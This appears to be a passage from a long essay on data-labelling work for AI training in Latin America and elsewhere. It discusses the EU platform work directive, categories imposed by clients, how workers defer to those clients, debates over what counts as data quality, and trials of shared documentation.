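| What workers in Venezuela described | What the directive requires |
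|---|---|
| Software closes accounts | A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| The platform gives no reason | The platform must give written reasons for closing an account or refusing pay |
| Asking questions may lead to a ban | Workers must have a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision |
| Workers do not know how the software judges them | The platform must disclose the main factors, their relative importance and the grounds for closure |
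| Newcomers have no reputation | Workers can take their ratings and reviews to another platform |

These rules would have entitled Juan to an explanation. A worker banned from a single task could also demand one, since the directive's definition of automated decisions includes access to assignments. But such a ban may not count as restricting an account, in which case software could still impose it without a human decision. Even where a human must decide, the decision could become a formality if an employee approves whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to employ enough trained staff with the power to overrule automated decisions.

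The directive also forbids platforms from identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's data. It does not clearly forbid comparing a selfie with the same person's identity card, as Airtm did.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Two days later, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had finished on time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements, and about ten countries had completed consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli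 (2026) warn in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the others risk fines. Unions also fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

Even full adoption would not help most of the people Posada interviewed. The directive applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An American platform must therefore follow the national rules when it closes the account of someone working in Italy, but the directive does not protect someone working in Caracas, even if the client is a European company.

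## How clients' instructions and distance from workers shape the data

European law now entitles some platform workers to know how software judges their answers. But on a labelling platform, the client decides which answers are correct, usually before any worker sees the data.

### From a product to a menu of labels

A company that wants software to find hateful posts must first decide what the software should catch, then turn that decision into categories such as "hate speech". Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, told Miceli and Posada that his team translates business requirements into labelling requirements. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes the same step at outsourcing companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia.

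In one hate speech task, the client offered two labels, "Hate Speech" and "None". Workers had to choose "Hate Speech" if a text referred to a hate group or contained discrimination, disparagement, negativity or violence against people based on a "protected attribute". Protected attributes are characteristics covered by US anti-discrimination law, such as race and religion.

On all three platforms, workers picked from a fixed list of labels and could not change a label or suggest a new one. Clickrating allowed comments on some tasks, but workers on Tasksource and Workerhub had no way to send feedback to the client.

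Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts for Workerhub, said that the instructions used simple examples but the real posts were more complicated. He said that the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If this post were a check item that the client had marked "None", answering "Hate Speech" would count as an error and lower Gonzalo's accuracy score. He would then have a good reason to answer "None" for similar posts. If he did, the client would receive a dataset in which a Latin American worker seemed to agree that such posts were harmless, and a system trained on it would not flag them. The dataset would treat the client's opinion as the ground truth and contain no record of the disagreement.

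Gonzalo was describing what he expected of the client, and Miceli and Posada do not report how the client labelled such a post. The definition in the two-label task might have covered it, since the sentence is hostile to people because of their ethnicity. Gonzalo may have misjudged the client, or the client may have applied its own rule loosely, and he had no way to find out which.

### Categories made in the United States

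Many of the 210 instruction documents in the joint study contained categories that made sense mainly to an American company.

| What workers had to label | What the client specified | Who or what fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Race of a person in a photograph | White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous | People whose countries divide race differently |
| Gender of a face in a box | Male, Female, or Other if the box contains no face | Anyone who is neither male nor female |
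| "Foreign language" | Any language except English | Most workers' own language |
| "Mail truck" | Examples only from the US Postal Service | Postal vehicles elsewhere |
| Search queries with several meanings, such as "apple" | The dominant or common meaning | Meanings more common outside the United States |

Many of the Latin American workers told Miceli and Posada that the racial categories did not make sense. The researchers suspect that clients used them to reduce their legal risk in the United States. That would be reasonable for a product sold only there, but the same data would be a poor basis for protecting people from discrimination by caste or economic class, which US law does not treat as protected attributes.

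Commercial aims shaped other categories. A social media company asked Clickrating workers whether posts were "building awareness". A post praising a restaurant's karaoke and food counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not, nor did personal or political posts. Someone who later saw the label in the dataset could easily misunderstand it without the instructions.

Most classification tasks on the platforms had only two options, sometimes with a third for errors and unclear cases. In one Workerhub task, workers had to mark images as racist or not. One image showed a cartoon frog watching crying figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven. Miceli and Posada considered it clearly antisemitic, but the client had told workers not to count this type of content as racist. The client may have dealt with antisemitism in a separate task, but a system trained on this dataset alone would learn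 that the image was acceptable.

Clients sometimes revised their instructions. In a street-scene task, the label "pedestrian" covered people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge, but the client had forgotten people lying down. It later added the label "pedestrian lying down", which confusingly also applied to people sitting on the ground. Unless the client had the earlier images relabelled, people in the same position would have different labels in different parts of the dataset. In another case, a client added videos to a task on sexual content whose instructions covered only images. Workers did not know how to apply the instructions to videos until the client issued a new version.

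Miceli and Posada quote these cases as illustrations and do not count how many of the 210 documents had similar problems, so the examples show that clients' assumptions reached the labels, but not how much of the data was affected.

### "Think like a machine"

Clients also discouraged workers from using their own judgement. One advertised a "high paying job", asked for patience and very careful answers, and warned, with a sad face, that workers who didn't comply would be banned. Workers who depended on the income had good reason to guess what the client wanted and not to argue.

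Tasksource taught this attitude in its unpaid "boot camp". Cecilia, one of its workers, recalled that coaches told trainees to "think like a machine and not like a human". They said that if a worker labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving vehicle might treat it as one and crash into it, and the worker, not the car, would be to blame. A wrong label can be dangerous, but the coaches put all the responsibility on the person who applies the categories and none on the company that chose them. However closely workers followed instructions, they could not label a person lying in the street until the client added a label for it.

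### Spanish guides and the value of agreement

Most of the workers knew little English. Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. Workers therefore used Google Translate and wrote guides in Spanish for one another. According to Posada, the guides explained the instructions, gave tips for working faster and included answers. In a guide to a hate speech task, one worker promised tips for avoiding bans and told readers that they still had to gain their own experience.

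Translation did not solve every problem. Yolima made most of her mistakes on Tasksource when labelling parts of bathrooms, because the platform had a different name for what she called a shower. She also wondered what Americans would call a *lavadero*, a laundry sink with a built-in washboard that is common in Latin American homes.

The guides probably prevented many misunderstandings, but they make agreement between workers weaker evidence that an answer is right. If five workers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, and all five will agree on only about a third of the questions. If all five instead copy their answers from a guide that is right 80% of the time, they will agree on every question but be right only 80% of the time, so a client who looked only at agreement would prefer the worse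 data.

Real workers fall somewhere between these extremes. Miceli and Posada found that many groups shared guides so that members would give the same answers as the majority. If the platforms treated the most common answer as correct, as the researchers infer, the guides helped create the consensus that the software then used to judge their answers.

### The data-production dispositif

Miceli and Posada use the term "data-production dispositif" for the combination of instructions, working conditions and software that leads workers to give the client's answer. Each part depends on the others. A worker could ignore an odd definition if no software checked the answers, and could more easily risk a low score with another source of income. The researchers argue that workers eventually take it for granted that the client is right, so nobody has to order them to obey.

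Fear seems to explain less of the workers' deference to clients at Alamo, the Argentine outsourcing company. Its workers had regular wages and could not lose their income over one disputed label. Yet when the researchers asked what they did if instructions were unclear, most said they would go with the client's opinion, because the client knew what it was building and how it planned to sell it. Some of this deference may be sensible, since a worker who knows little about a product has reason to trust the company that makes it.

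In his 2023 chapter in *Decoding Digital Authoritarianism*, Posada makes a stronger charge, "epistemic authoritarianism" ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). He argues that clients and platforms decide what counts as true, enforce those decisions with software and threats, and leave workers no way to object. The other chapters mostly discuss governments that use technology to watch or silence people, and Posada extends the idea of authoritarianism to private companies.

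The comparison with governments has limits, because any dataset needs someone to choose its categories, and a company that defines "mail truck" for its own product is not suppressing anyone's beliefs. The comparison is more convincing when the labels concern people who had no part in choosing them, such as the targets of a hateful post. Anyone making it also needs to separate the client's authority to choose the correct answer from the platform's authority to punish workers who give another, since a better appeals process on the platform would not change the client's definition of hate speech.

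### Two meanings of data quality

The clients in the joint study considered data good if it followed the instructions. "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines," Dean said. Posada defines quality in the chapter as "the capacity of data to yield insightful actionable outcomes without reproducing societal harms".

If a carmaker instructs workers to label every person on a street as a "pedestrian" and they all do so, the data meet its standard perfectly. Posada points out that the carmaker may still miss differences that matter for safety, because the label does not distinguish a child, an elderly person or someone in a wheelchair.

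Clients can measure their definition by counting mismatches, but the count doesn't show whether an instruction is bad. Posada's definition can identify bad instructions, but it is much harder to apply. The harm depends on what the client builds, and people disagree about what is harmful, so nobody can score it from the labels alone.

### Working without knowing why

Workers could seldom judge the consequences of their labels because they did not know what the data were for. Subcontracting made this worse. Clickrating recruited people to work on Tasker, the search-engine company's platform, where they compared the company's results with a competitor's. A worker with a question about such a task had to deal with two companies and, in some cases, a non-disclosure agreement in a language they could barely read.

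Posada connects this secrecy to a leak of photographs taken by robot vacuum cleaners. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Venezuelan workers for Scale AI had shared images from development versions of iRobot's Roomba. The images showed people in private settings, including their bathrooms. iRobot had sent the images to data workers to label the objects in the homes. Posada had documented what may be a related episode, in which workers did not know what the images were for and discussed their privacy concerns in unmoderated online groups, where the platform could not punish them.

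He concludes that alienating workers and discouraging feedback put personal data at risk. A private channel for workers' concerns would have given them an alternative to a public group. But the leak is also a reason for confidentiality, since the people in the photographs presumably did not want more strangers to see them. The client could have explained the task's purpose without relaxing its control over the images.

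Such controls applied to a sensitive project at Alamo, whose largest client, an e-commerce corporation, wanted software that could detect fake identity cards. Workers photographed their own and their relatives' cards, then altered names, addresses and portraits to produce fakes. They signed consent forms and used an interface with special security measures. When some became uneasy, managers assured them that nobody would misuse the cards, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented the managers from fully explaining the client's idea.

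### Asking questions at Alamo

Alamo's managers had far more contact with clients than platform workers did. They helped the e-commerce corporation write its instructions, explained them to workers in meetings and stayed available for questions. If something was inconsistent, a team leader could ask the client.

In one project, a client let the workers invent labels for vehicles in video of a road. The client wanted "neutral Spanish", without local idioms, so workers and managers spent a long time discussing which words it would consider neutral. Of the many projects the researchers observed at Alamo, this was the only one in which workers helped to create the categories.

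More often, communication served to make everyone label the same way. A quality analyst described the briefings as meetings for "criteria alignment". Workers' concerns had to pass through several layers of management and hardly ever reached the client. So these workers could find out what the client meant more easily than platform workers could, but they had little more power to change it.

### The case for uniform labels

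Clients have good reasons to want uniformity. If two workers label the same object differently, a system trained on both labels gets contradictory examples. Eva, who manages an outsourcing company in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that labelling problems came less from laziness than from people interpreting the same thing differently. A social media company also has to apply one policy to all its users, which it could not do if the decision about a post depended on which worker saw it.

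Hube and colleagues (2019) made a similar case against workers' personal opinions. They argued that people with extreme views can distort tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, and proposed a way to reduce the effect. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) reply that this research overestimates workers' freedom. A worker who risks a ban for departing from the instructions has little room to insert their own opinions, and the client, who helps design the data, has biases too.

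They illustrate the point with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015, the company's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America and closed their accounts. More varied training data might have taught the software to recognise those names, but it would not have settled who should decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed the policy.

Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Consistency matters most when the categories are clear and it is obvious what counts as a mistake, such as failing to label a pedestrian. When workers label hate speech, their disagreements may be informative, and a client could apply one policy while recording that Latin American workers tended to object to it.

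### Do better conditions produce better data?

Posada mainly argues in the 2023 chapter that better data require better working conditions, because engaged workers with rights will point out errors. His evidence comes largely from the joint study, which did not measure label error. The client staff had all used both outsourcing companies and platforms, and they preferred the companies' data to the platforms' cheaper data.

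The clients' experience is some evidence that better working conditions improve data, but outsourcing companies also had reviewers, specialist knowledge and stable teams, any of which could reduce errors. The conditions were not generous either. Alamo paid the Argentine minimum wage, about 1.70 dollars an hour in 2019. And when clients praised the quality of the data, they presumably meant that it followed their instructions. For Posada, quality means fewer social harms, so the clients' praise cannot show that better conditions produce better data in his sense.

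Experiments on pay only partly support his claim. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied what people earned for tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Higher pay led them to do more work but not better work. The researchers suggested that people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded. However, paying for a completed quota produced better work at a lower cost than paying for each piece.

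Mason and Watts's finding is evidence against the idea that a higher piece rate is enough to improve labels, but they did not test whether secure employment, a right of appeal or contact with the client would improve them. Researchers could test this by giving similar workers the same items under different conditions and comparing their errors. For contested categories such as hate speech, people other than the client would also need to judge the labels, or the comparison would again measure only how well workers obeyed the client. Fair pay would be justified even if it did not improve the data.

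### Feedback and shared documentation

Posada wants workers to have a say in how companies produce data. In the chapter, he recommends formal channels for their feedback and support for cooperatives, non-profits and other enterprises that put workers first. He admits that good intentions are not enough and cites reports of possible union-busting at Sama, a company that presents itself as an ethical employer.

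Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) describe a more open process in *Reimagining Data Work*. They report on workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news about gender-related violence in several languages and over several rounds. The researchers treated the participants' knowledge as expertise and used the labelling to start discussions. The paper is a case study of how to organise such work and does not test accuracy experimentally. The participants also had a stake in the subject that someone labelling warehouse shelves may lack.

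Posada and his colleagues tried a more modest remedy in commercial data work by developing documents that workers, managers and clients could share. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports on two and a half years of research with Alamo and with Action Data, a Bulgarian company that by 2021 was passing most of its projects to workers in Syria. The research included 33 interviews and five workshops.

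Alamo built a wiki describing each project's goals, tools and best practices. Some clients read it and added information, but maintaining it created extra work for Alamo's staff. Managers restricted access because clients wanted confidentiality, and some workers did not know they could use it to look at other projects. Sole, a team leader, asked, "Who am I doing this for?" Over time, the wiki came to reflect what clients wanted to see.

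Action Data designed three forms: one to define a project, one to describe the dataset and one to review problems afterwards. The forms were in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read, and mainly served managers and clients. In one workshop, researchers from a Nordic university, who had ordered labels for thermal video of a harbour, had to imagine what the workers would want to know. They suggested questions about label types, unusual cases and precision. The workers added questions about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or those who had to look at it.

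Workers at both companies wanted to know who the client was and how it would use the data, and they wanted their comments to reach the client. Those at Action Data also asked for difficulty ratings and clear rules for accepting or rejecting work, since both affected their pay. The researchers did not test whether any of this reduced labelling errors, and neither company was a labelling platform. The trials show that a shared document can leave workers as uninformed as before if clients control what goes into it and who may read it.

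On the last day of the Action Data workshops, the researchers met the Syrian workers without managers or clients present. They had planned to discuss documentation, but the workers mostly wanted to talk about earning a living wage.
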